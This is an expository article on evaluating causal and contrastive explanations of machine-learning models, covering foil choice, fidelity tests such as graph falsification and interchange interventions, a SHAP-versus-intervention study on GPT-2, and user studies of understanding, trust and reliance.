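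When a decision has only two possible outcomes, the alternative is clear, although the analyst still has to choose a comparison case for the attribution. When there are more outcomes, a common shortcut is to use the model's second choice as the alternative, as some of the examples in the grid study did. That is the outcome that came closest to being chosen, but it may not be the one the explainee expected. For example, a birdwatcher who thought she saw a raven learns little from an explanation of why the program chose "crow" over "magpie".

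For a numerical prediction, the normal value in the circumstances is often a better guess at the foil than the overall average. For the bike manager, that value is the seasonal forecast of 80. When the question follows a change or a comparison, the foil can be an earlier prediction for the same person or the result of a similar case. Lipton also requires the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, which helps to rule out remote foils, such as an emu for a crow.

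For some systems, formal rules can identify the implicit foil, which is the unstated alternative to the outcome that occurred. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) defines the implicit foil for programs that reach conclusions by weighing arguments that attack one another. Such a rule identifies the alternatives that the system's structure makes relevant, without information about what a particular person expected.

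Asking the explainee is more reliable, and a short list of likely foils makes the question easy to answer. If asking is impractical, the explanation should state the foil it assumes first, so that the explainee can easily spot a wrong guess: "Compared with a normal day at this time of year, the forecast is 30 lower because the day is cool." A manager who had last year's figure in mind can then choose that comparison instead.

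## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

"The forecast is 30 lower because the day is cool for the season" combines a claim about the weather with a claim about the model, and either can be false while the other is true.

A causal explanation can be wrong because its graph misrepresents the world or because the model does not use the relations in the graph. Data about the features can reveal the first error, but detecting the second requires experiments on the model. Those experiments test the explanation's fidelity, which is how accurately it describes the model.

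### Testing the graph against data

A causal graph implies that each variable, once its direct causes are known, is independent of everything except its own effects. The earlier graph season → temperature → heating implies one such independence, between season and heating demand on days with the same temperature. An analyst can test every implied independence and count how many fail.

The count of failures means little without a comparison, because no test of this kind has a known false-alarm rate for all data. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) provides a comparison by shuffling the graph's variable names while leaving the arrows in place. A graph passes if at most 5% of its shuffled versions have as few failures as the original.

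Eulig and colleagues tried this on three real datasets. The protein and car datasets already had accepted graphs, and they derived the graph for the third from records of which computer services call one another.

| Data | Variables | Cases | Predicted independences that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in cells | 11 | 853 | 8% |
| Cloud computing services | 39 | 432 | 22% |
| Cars and fuel use | 6 | 398 | 50% |

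All three graphs passed, although an analyst who tolerated only 5% failures would have rejected every one of them.

Passing the test is weak evidence, however. In the simulations, the test rejected wrong graphs in every setting only when they had about 1.5 errors for each true arrow, though half an error per arrow was enough on the real data. Some graphs cannot fail. The names in season → temperature → heating can be arranged in six ways. Two of these put temperature in the middle, so they predict the same independence, and a third of the shuffled graphs will always do as well as the original. The graph season → temperature predicts no independence, so there is nothing to test. Eulig and colleagues include a second calculation that identifies such graphs.

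They also advise caution with graphs from causal discovery, since many discovery algorithms already use the same independences to draw the arrows. Even so, the graphs from two of three discovery algorithms did no better than random on the protein data.

### Same forecasts, different workings

A correct graph still leaves open what the model does. Suppose one program returns $100\,X_2$ directly. Another works out the expected temperature for the season, $0.8\,X_1$, finds how far the day departs from it, and combines the two:

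$$80\,X_1 + 100\,(X_2 - 0.8\,X_1) = 100\,X_2$$

The two programs give the same forecast for every input, so no test that only changes inputs and records outputs can distinguish them. But the explanation "The model compared the day with its season" is true only of the longer program.

An undated blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a test called the interchange intervention. The analyst runs the model on two cases, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output is what the proposed causal model predicts. The two bike days from the earlier section both have a temperature of 0.5, but the warm-season day is 0.3 below its seasonal norm and the other is 1.3 above. Copying the 1.3 into the warm-season day's run should change the longer program's forecast from 50 to 80 + 130 = 210. No swap between these days changes the shorter program's forecast, because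 that program uses only the temperature.

The share of swaps that give the predicted output measures how closely a network follows the causal model. According to the Stanford AI Lab, a network can perform its task perfectly and still score badly on this measure. It is hard to know which internal value to swap, because a large network has an astronomical number of candidates. A failed search therefore does not prove that the network lacks the step being searched for.

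### CAGE and the model that ignores the graph

The gap between graph and model appears in experiments by Breuer, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *CAGE*. Their method produces global explanations, which score each feature for its contribution to the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. The value function is

$$v(S) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],\, Y\bigr)\bigr]$$

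where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a prediction is from the real outcome $Y$. A feature scores highly if setting it to its actual value reduces the error a great deal. Breuer and colleagues compared CAGE with SAGE, an existing method that does not use a causal graph.

They simulated three datasets with known equations and trained a linear regression and a small neural network on each. With three independent features of equal effect, CAGE and SAGE agreed. The next dataset followed these rules:

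$$X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_1 + 2X_2 + X_3 + \text{noise}$$

Raising $X_1$ or $X_3$ by 1 raises the outcome by 3 in total, and raising $X_2$ by 1 raises it by 2. For the linear regression, SAGE ranked $X_2$ first because it has the largest weight, while CAGE ranked it last, matching the order of the total effects. Breuer and colleagues add that a feature fully explained by its causes gets no importance. That would be wrong here, since $X_2$ has an effect of 2.

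The published equations do not produce this ranking. With squared error as the loss and a variance of 2 for $X_3$, the exact CAGE scores are 5 for $X_1$, 16 for $X_2$ and 10 for $X_3$. $X_2$ comes first because its actual value reflects the other two, so knowing $X_2$ alone removes 28 of the 31 units of avoidable error. Breuer and colleagues report the match with known effects in charts and words but give no error figures, so the discrepancy is hard to trace.

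In the last dataset, $X_1$ affects the outcome only through two other features, but its total effect, 2.6, is the largest. CAGE gave it a small score when explaining the neural network. The graph was correct, so the low score must come from the network or from errors in estimating the scores. Breuer and colleagues suspect the network is the cause. They say that adding causal knowledge to an explanation does not necessarily mean that the model relies on that knowledge. They did not look inside the network, so this remains a plausible guess.

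The results were even less clear on real data, where the correct scores are unknown. On 1,500 cases from an Alzheimer's study, with seven features and models that were 85% and 88% accurate, CAGE and SAGE scores differed little. CAGE lowered the scores of features that are effects of others, but did not shift credit to the root causes as it had in simulations. Breuer and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned only correlations, or that the partial graph left out too much. Weak causal effects in the data could also explain the result.

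A proof in the same paper has the same gap. It is meant to show that a feature with no causal effect on the outcome scores zero, but it holds only if the model's output doesn't depend on that feature either. A model that uses coffee drinking as a stand-in for smoking, as in the earlier lung-cancer example, violates this condition.

### CXPlain and the word "causal"

A method can also be causal in a sense that readers do not expect. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains a second model to estimate how much worse the original model's predictions become when an input is missing. It follows the economist Clive Granger's definition, under which one variable causes another if leaving it out makes the other harder to predict. This definition requires that the cause comes first and that no relevant variable is missing. A model's inputs and output meet both conditions, so Schwab and Karlen can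 call the resulting scores causal. The scores describe only the model and do not show how one feature affects another.

Zečević, Dhami and colleagues argue in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (2021) that such scores are not necessarily causal explanations, even when a structural causal model is available. Their example is Hans, an invented 93-year-old with poor mobility. Age affects diet and health, diet affects health, and only health directly affects mobility. They gave CXPlain this causal model and used the method to explain Hans's poor mobility. Age got the highest score, followed by diet and then health.

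The scores do not show that health is the direct cause of Hans's mobility, that age and diet act through health, or that his age harms his mobility while his good diet helps it. For a similar patient, age and diet changed places, and for another, neither mattered. Zečević and colleagues propose instead following the causal arrows backwards and putting them into words. Their explanation is that Hans's mobility is bad because of his bad health, which is mostly due to his age, although he eats well.

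CXPlain does omit the directions and links, because its formula has no place for a causal graph. The strange ranking is harder to interpret. A predictor that had learned the true equation would use only health, so removing age would not make it less accurate. Either this predictor relied on age and CXPlain described it correctly, or the scores were wrong about the predictor. The example does not show which is true, and one invented case cannot show how often the problem occurs. The proposed alternative also explains the causal model itself, so it could not reveal whether a black box departs from that model.

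### What the usual tests can miss

Researchers most often test attributions on synthetic data, where they know the true effects because they wrote the equations. But the trained model may not have learned those equations, so an explanation that reports the true effects can be false of the model, as in the tests of Causal SHAP that counted any credit for coffee as an error. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by also writing the model by hand, but then they test the method only on simple formulas.

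A more direct test is to change an input and check whether the output changes by the amount given in the explanation. The marginal score of +50 for temperature passes, because setting the temperature field to its average lowers the forecast by 50. Season's causal score of +80 describes a change of season that also changes the temperature, so changing the season field alone, which does nothing, doesn't test it. If the analyst sets the season to 0 and lets the temperature fall by 0.8, the forecast drops by 80, which matches the score. The symmetric score of +40 matches neither change, because it averages over two orders. Changing one input can also miss shared causes, as with the two smoke sensors that can each trigger the alarm alone.

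To check an explanation, the analyst must change the original model, not a simplified copy. *DiConStruct* and foil trees both draw their explanations from a copy, and an experiment on that copy would agree with the explanation almost automatically. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces the workings of an image generator through such a copy, makes this point about its own test. It removes the 30 most influential internal features from the original generator and compares the effects with those the copy predicted.

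Deletion tests are the counterpart of insertion tests like the one applied to Causal SHAP, and remove the highest-ranked features first. Schwab and Karlen masked the top 10% of pixels in 100 images of handwritten digits and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Both kinds of test check only the ranking, not the size of the scores or any links between features. They can also penalise a causal explanation for crediting a feature with effects that pass through other features. On the warm-season bike day, the symmetric causal scores are +40 for season and +10 for temperature. Inserting season first leaves the forecast at 0, whereas the marginal ranking inserts temperature first, which immediately raises the forecast to 50.

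A good result on these tests therefore does not confirm a causal graph. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a different method, also called CAGE, that traces influence through a language model's written reasoning. With two small models, it beat a simpler attribution method in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. This supports its ranking of the inputs, but the tests did not cover the links between reasoning steps. Sarpong and Commey add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

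### SHAP scores and interventions inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with direct interventions on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder described the model's seventh layer with 32,768 features.

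Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, known as probes, on the internal features to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. A linear probe got 76% of sentences right and a small neural network 74%. They then applied three attribution methods (SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input) to each probe on 2,000 sentences not used in training. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input score a feature by how sensitive the output is to small changes in it. The probes' own weights served as a baseline.

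To measure causal effects, the researchers increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They tested 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. The table gives rank correlations between scores and effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The "size" correlations ignore plus and minus signs, and the "direction" correlations include them.

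| Probe | Scores | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| Neural network | SHAP | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient × Input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | Probe weights | −0.01 | no sign available |

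Bold marks the correlations that remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, which is needed because running many tests produces some apparent findings by chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed count four such correlations out of eight for the linear probe and two out of seven for the neural network. The three attribution methods are mathematically identical for a linear probe, so its four significant correlations amount to two distinct results out of four.

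Even these results depended on the set-up. None of the seven neural-network results survived when the intervention covered every word position instead of only the last, and none of the 150 tests survived in a repetition with ten random draws of 20 features. However, samples of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate association, and SHAP's average correlation with the size of the effects was still 0.26 for the linear probe. The evidence points to a weak relation with the size of the effects and no detectable relation with their direction.

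The attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the interventions. For the neural-network probe, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. An analyst who took this agreement as confirmation would have been misled, because the methods can miss the same things.

SHAP scores averaged over sentences matched the direction of the features' effects less well than scores for individual sentences. In a test on 100 sentences, limited to the features active in each one, the individual scores correlated with the signed effects at 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes, and the averaged scores at −0.31 and −0.44. The individual scores did better mainly because the averaged scores were negatively correlated with the effects.

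Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether their measurements could detect a known cause. They added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from others. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. They then measured how well SHAP identified the internal features that the edit had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and that each change is too slight to detect.

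SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions acted on GPT-2, a difference that Xie and Al-Moubayed chose deliberately. The poor match therefore does not show that SHAP miscalculated. For the linear probe the Shapley values are exact, so the mismatch must come from differences between the probe and GPT-2, or from how the experiment measured the effects. A probe can classify sentences using features that GPT-2 hardly uses to choose its next word. The results show that a correct explanation of a stand-in can be a poor explanation of the system people want to understand. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and it did not test attributions that use a causal graph.

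### An order of checks

The checks below start with those that can make the later ones unnecessary.

| Check | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. State what each number or sentence claims, whether it concerns the model or the world, and what comparison it uses | Reword the claim until some result could contradict it |
| 2. Run the method on a hand-written formula with known scores | Correct or replace the method before explaining a real model |
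| 3. Test the independences that the causal graph implies | Correct the graph, or use marginal scores, which do not need one. If the graph cannot fail the test, label its arrows as assumptions |
| 4. Change the original model's inputs in the way the explanation describes | Withdraw the claim about the model, then look for an inaccurate imitation or the wrong value function |
| 5. If the explanation describes steps inside the model, swap the internal values | Remove the claim about the steps, and present the causal link only as a fact about the world |

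## Testing whether people understand more

A manager who reads that "the day is cool for the season" may wrongly conclude that the model uses the season, even if the statement is true of both the weather and the model. Only an experiment with people can show whether adding causal links or a contrast to an attribution reduces such mistakes.

### The experiment that would settle it

In the ideal experiment, all participants see the same model, the same cases and the same bars, and only the text beside the bars differs. For the warm-season bike day, the marginal scores are 0 for season and +50 for temperature. Four randomly chosen groups could read these texts:

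| Group | Text beside the bars |
|---|---|
| Attribution alone | None |
| Extra facts | "In this season the temperature averages 0.8. On this day it was 0.5." |
| Causal link | "This season raises the temperature to 0.8 on average. On this day it was 0.5." |
| Contrast | "The forecast is 50 rather than 80 because the temperature was 0.5 rather than 0.8." |

The texts for the extra-facts and causal-link groups contain the same numbers and are almost equally long, but only the causal-link text includes the claim that the season is a cause. Any difference between these groups would therefore come from that claim. Without the extra-facts group, an improvement might only mean that people do better with more information. The contrast text is harder to match because it has to include the foil's forecast of 80.

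Most people already know that seasons affect the temperature, so they may supply the causal link themselves. The experiment therefore also needs cases with unfamiliar features, such as proteins in a blood sample, and it should record what participants believe about the features before they see any explanation.

The study would also have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers need about 64 people per group, or 256 for all four. With 20 people per group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

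"Understanding" covers several abilities, and an explanation may improve one and damage another. The experiment should therefore measure them separately:

| Measure | Question about the bike day | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | What would the model forecast at a temperature of 0.8? | 80 |
| Effect of changing an input | What if someone typed 0 into the season field and changed nothing else? | Still 50 |
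| Effect of changing a fact | What would the forecast have been for the same weather pattern in an average season? | −30 |
| Belief about the world | Does mild weather make people cycle more? | The explanation gives no evidence on this |
| Quality of decisions | How many bikes should the company put out? | Compare with the number people hired |
| Reliance | Would you use this forecast or your own? | Use the forecast only when it is the better one |
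| Satisfaction | How clear and helpful was the explanation? | None |

The second and third questions are the most useful for testing a causal link. People who learn that the season matters may get better at the third question and worse at the second, because they expect the season field to matter too. A single score for understanding would not show that the two results had moved in opposite directions.

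Satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect, but people judge their own understanding poorly. When Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood devices such as zips and locks, their ratings tended to be high but fell after they tried to explain step by step how the devices worked. Warren and colleagues found a similar gap between satisfaction and understanding with a program that predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some participants read that a driver would have been under the limit with fewer drinks, while others read that he was over it because he had drunk a lot. The first group reported more satisfaction and trust, but both groups improved about equally at predicting the program's decisions. The two kinds of explanation were well matched, but neither added causal links to an attribution.

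### Predicting what a system will do

The most encouraging result for causal explanations comes from a study of action influence models by Madumal and colleagues. These models trace an agent's action through its effects to its goal. In the study, 120 participants watched agents play a strategy game and predicted what the agents would do next. Those who received causal explanations of the agents' behaviour predicted more accurately and were more satisfied than those who received no explanation or a simpler one. The study does not isolate the effect of the causal links, because the causal explanations gave more information about the agent's goals. It also had no group that saw feature attributions.

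Contrastive explanations did less well in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022). Participants saw an agent's position in a maze and a decision tree describing its behaviour, and predicted its next move. A complete tree gave a move at every end point, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the agent differed from a player called Alice, and otherwise indicated that it would do the same as her. Participants had already memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

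Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people online and kept the 51 who passed the practice questions within two attempts. Each participant used both kinds of tree, in small versions with four or five end points and large ones with nine or ten. The table shows the share of correct predictions and the statistically significant differences in speed and perceived difficulty.

| Size of complete tree | Size of contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significant differences |
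|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Complete felt easier |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete was faster and felt easier |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | None |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete was faster |

The contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they were half the size. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, so the 92% is not good evidence for these trees either. Participants probably answered more slowly because they had to read the tree, recall Alice's rule and then apply it.

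Two of the four comparisons use explanations of matched size, so they separate the effect of contrast from that of length. But they compare two ways of describing a whole strategy, and do not add a contrast to an attribution. Participants had also only just learned Alice's rule, which was arbitrary, whereas the manager who expected a forecast of 80 already has a foil in mind and does not need to memorise one. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contrast might help more when complete explanations become too large to follow, but their experiment did not test this.

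Whether a contrastive explanation helps also depends on the task. In a study by Amitai and Amir, people were better at choosing the better of two agents when they saw an explanation of where the agents differed than when they saw a complete summary of each. The contrast gives people the information they need for that choice, but to predict a single move they have to work out what the contrast leaves out.

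### Reaching a goal with a model

The study by Hoque and Mueller is the most direct comparison of feature attributions with a causal graph. Its 18 participants, who had no expertise in machine learning, each used both a simplified version of Outcome-Explorer's interactive graph and SHAP charts with boxes for changing the inputs. The same causal model made the predictions in both. In one task, participants started with a house that matched their preferences and had to lower its predicted price from 35,000 to 25,000 dollars, making the fewest and smallest changes they could. Other tasks used diabetes data.

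The main measure was how often people changed a variable that could not affect the outcome, for example because they had already fixed the variable it acts through.

| Average per participant | SHAP charts | Causal graph | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to variables with no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Changes to all variables | 12.74 | 10.21 | No |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 6.11 | Yes |
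| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 5.08 | 5.96 | Yes |

Trust and the time taken did not differ significantly. Hoque and Mueller attribute the similar totals to people who used the graph spending more effort exploring the variables that did matter. Their averages hardly support this. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 7.06 changes with SHAP and 7.21 with the graph, so the total fell by almost the full reduction of 2.7 changes. The total varied so much between participants that a group of 18 was too small to show whether its reduction was real.

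People who were given SHAP charts saw that a variable had an importance of zero and changed it anyway. Some suspected that it might affect the outcome indirectly through other variables. A causal graph shows whether a variable has such indirect effects.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the causal links. The graph showed people the model itself and blurred the arrows into a variable as soon as they fixed its value, so they could see which variables had stopped mattering. SHAP charts that greyed out the same variables might have reduced the number of changes people needed by just as much, without showing any causal links. The participants were also all between 19 and 35 years old, and the interface was new to them, so the results may not hold for older or more experienced users.

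### Trust and the decision to intervene

Two experiments with a simulated firefighting robot come close to the ideal design in different ways. The robot searches a burning office building for victims and estimates the moral sensitivity of each decision, such as whether to send in a firefighter to rescue someone. It makes the less sensitive decisions itself and leaves the others to its human supervisor, who can also take a decision back from the robot. The feature attributions explain the sensitivity estimate using facts about the fire, such as the number of victims.

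*The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting* (Wu, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, tested adding a contrast to these attributions. Half of the 40 students saw only the attributions, while the other half also saw which changes to the facts would have led the robot to the opposite choice about who should decide. Average trust in the robot's ability, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.82 in the group that saw the contrast and 5.38 in the group that didn't. The group that saw the contrast was less satisfied with the explanations (3.59 compared with 3.89 out of 5) and overruled the robot in 1.6% of its decisions, compared with 6% in the other group.

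Only the difference in trust was significant, with a p-value of 0.029. The published statistics match a Wilcoxon test for paired data, which is unsuitable for two groups of different people. A t-test based on the published averages gives about 0.03 for an increase in trust and 0.06 for a difference in either direction, so the evidence is borderline. The p-value of 0.97 for satisfaction comes from testing only for an improvement. Testing for a difference in either direction gives about 0.06, so the drop in satisfaction is about as credible as the rise in trust.

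Wu suggests that people may have overruled the robot less because they understood it better. The experiment did not measure understanding, though, and people may also have trusted the robot more, including when it was wrong. Unlike the other experiments here, this one gave both groups the attributions and changed only the contrast. But the contrast group also had more to read, which some participants may have found a burden under time pressure. The text gave the changed facts without naming the opposite choice, so participants had to work out that choice themselves.

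In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested a different kind of causal information. They divided 72 participants into three groups. One received no additional explanation, another saw SHAP attributions, and the third read about the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Everyone worked with two versions of a robot, one of which left more decisions to the human.

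People who read about consequences overruled the robot more often than either other group, usually to make the decision themselves. With the more independent robot, they did so increasingly often as moral sensitivity rose above about 4 on the robot's 0-to-6 scale. An earlier survey by Verhagen and colleagues found that people become uncomfortable with a robot deciding at about 4.2, so the additional interventions came mostly where people generally want a human to decide. People who saw attributions or no explanation did not show this rise in interventions.

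This looks like better-judged reliance, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust, on a combined measure of human control, or on the share of victims rescued. Nearly everyone rescued all the victims, so the task left little room for improvement. Participants also understood the robots less well than their confident supervision might suggest. Only 53% noticed a difference between the two versions, although one left 71% of decisions to the human and the other left 19%.

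The comparison does not isolate causal information either. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand and used them to replace the attributions rather than add to them. The consequences were also about the fire, while the attributions were about the robot's estimate of moral sensitivity. People may have intervened because the text reminded them that lives were at stake, and a reminder without causal content might have had the same effect.

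Explanations can also go unused. In the triage study by van der Waa and colleagues, experienced ambulance nurses worked with a software agent to assign patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or treatment at home during a simulated pandemic. The agent could explain its confidence, the features behind its advice and, in contrastive explanations, why it preferred one option to another. The nurses made little use of these explanations during the task, but said afterwards that they were useful. The researchers suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the agent may explain this. Because the study explored three ways of dividing the work and relied on interviews and thinking aloud, it cannot show what the contrastive explanations added to the attributions. It does show why researchers should record whether people look at explanations as well as asking whether they like them.

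Explanations may persuade the people who read them to follow bad advice. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, studied a system that advises people with diabetes on their insulin dose. They compared giving no explanation with giving two kinds of contrastive explanation, one stating the rule that separated the advice from the alternative and the other giving examples of similar situations. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither kind of explanation improved their decisions, and both seemed to make people follow the advice even when it was wrong.

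The paper suggests that the explanations failed to improve decisions because they covered only details of a single decision, not the underlying causes. This is a reasonable argument for testing causal explanations, but it isn't evidence that they work. The experiment had no group that saw causal links and no group that saw only attributions.

### What standard metrics say about people

Testing people is slow, so researchers often rely on automatic metrics such as the insertion and deletion tests from the previous section. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* examined whether such metrics predict how people respond to an explanation. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases involving fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's risk score for each case, usually with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons.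 They then said whether the case was a risk, how confident they were, and whether the explanation was clear.

The researchers used eight variants of Shapley values and kept the screen the same for all of them. The table gives odds ratios for five of the variants. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and higher values are better for accuracy and clarity. Accuracy and confidence are relative to cases with no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

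| Unknown features come from | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data at large, drawn together (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| The data at large, each drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Cases similar in the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

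No variant significantly improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence: the conditional values, the altered cases, and a variant that replaced unknown features with their averages. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate may rely too much on the model. The claim in the paper's summary that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is slightly too strong, since the odds ratio for one variant was only 1.02.

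The finding about accuracy is also less certain than it sounds. For conditional values, the 95% confidence interval of the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right in 75% of cases without an explanation, that interval would put their accuracy with one between 67% and 81%. The study therefore rules out a large benefit from these explanations, but not a moderate one.

The metrics were poor guides to people's responses. The variant based on real cases in a chosen range did best on the insertion test and on two other metrics, which measured how concentrated the scores were and how strongly they changed when the prediction changed, but participants tended to find it confusing. The variant that replaced unknown features with zeros did best on the deletion test but had the lowest odds for clarity, at 0.57. Across individual cases, no metric was associated with greater clarity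 or confidence, and people were less confident when the scores were concentrated on a few features.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* still recommends using the metrics to find faults in a method, but testing separately with people. There is no reason to expect a test of whether scores describe the model correctly to predict whether people find them clear, and finding them clear or feeling confident is not the same as understanding. The study did not ask participants to predict the model's output or the effect of a change, so it does not show whether the metrics predict how well people can do either.

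The study also provides no direct evidence about causal Shapley values, which the researchers left out because they take too long to compute and require strong causal assumptions. It does provide evidence about contrast, because the last two variants in the table compare a case with others chosen for their predictions, much like the attributions against a foil described earlier. The bar chart stayed the same size, so this is a well-matched test of changing the comparison. Neither variant improved accuracy. But participants did not know which variant they were seeing, and an attribution against a foil can hardly answer the question of someone who does not know what the foil is.

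### Causal diagrams and existing beliefs

Psychologists have studied causal diagrams without any AI model, which makes the effect of the diagram easier to see. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) found that people could use causal information to make choices in unfamiliar situations. In everyday matters such as health, where people already had beliefs, a diagram did not reliably help and could make their choices worse.

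This is a problem for explanations of real decisions, because the people who receive them usually know something about the subject. A bike-rental manager has ideas about weather and customers, and a loan applicant has ideas about what banks want. If a diagram conflicts with these ideas, the person must decide which to believe. Even a diagram that agrees with these ideas may distract the person from a simple judgment they could already make well. The results do not show which of these happens when a diagram explains a model to someone who knows the subject but not how the model works.

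Simplifying the diagram may help. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested diagrams about everyday decisions in five experiments. People chose better when a diagram contained only the causes relevant to their choice, or when the researchers highlighted the relevant path in a larger diagram. Even a little extra information made their choices worse. Letting people choose how much to see did not solve this, because those who asked for the most complex information did worse, as did those who thought they needed none.

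These findings support showing a single route through a causal graph rather than the whole one. They also give some support to contrast, since a foil is meant to select the causes that matter for one question. Selecting them badly can cause problems, as in the maze experiment, where the contrastive trees left out information that people then had to recall. For the bike manager, a good selection would be one link from season to temperature and one from temperature to the forecast, with the expected 80 stated beside the actual 50.

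Zheng and colleagues compared decisions made with and without causal information, and Kleinberg and Marsh varied how much of it people received. Neither set of experiments tested the effect of adding causal links to an attribution, because the participants saw no attributions and had no model to understand. Their results are still a reason to run that test with both familiar and unfamiliar features, and with both a full and a simplified graph.

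### Mistaking the model for the world

An explanation of a model can also lead people to believe things about the world that it doesn't support. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants higher if they have a landline, because landline owners in the data repaid their loans more often. "You would have got the loan if you had a landline" may be true of the model, but a reader could take it to mean that having a landline makes people more likely to repay their debts.

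Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested for this mistake in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions about the world?*, which describes two experiments with a total of 364 people. In the first, participants who read counterfactual explanations of a system's predictions became more likely to believe that the features the system used were real-world causes. The explanations did not include this claim, and a system that has only learned associations could not justify it.

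In the second experiment, the researchers tried to reduce the effect on participants' beliefs by telling them that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causal relations. This weakened the effect, which suggests that a short warning can help, but people who read it may still hold a weaker form of the mistaken belief.

Tešić and Hahn's experiments show that explanations of a model can affect people's beliefs about the world, but they do not test the effect of adding causal links to an attribution. Such links could reduce or worsen the confusion. A diagram with separate arrows for the weather and the model might help people keep the two apart, but it might also make every arrow look like an established fact, including those that describe only the model.

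A general warning would not suit such a diagram, because some of its causal claims are justified. In the bike explanation, "this is only a correlation" is a fair warning about temperature and the number of people who hire bikes, but it is wrong about season and temperature. Labels on each link, as in the earlier section on showing causal links, could make this distinction. Researchers could test the labels by giving them to some people and the general warning to others, then asking both groups whether the season affects the temperature and whether mild weather makes people cycle.
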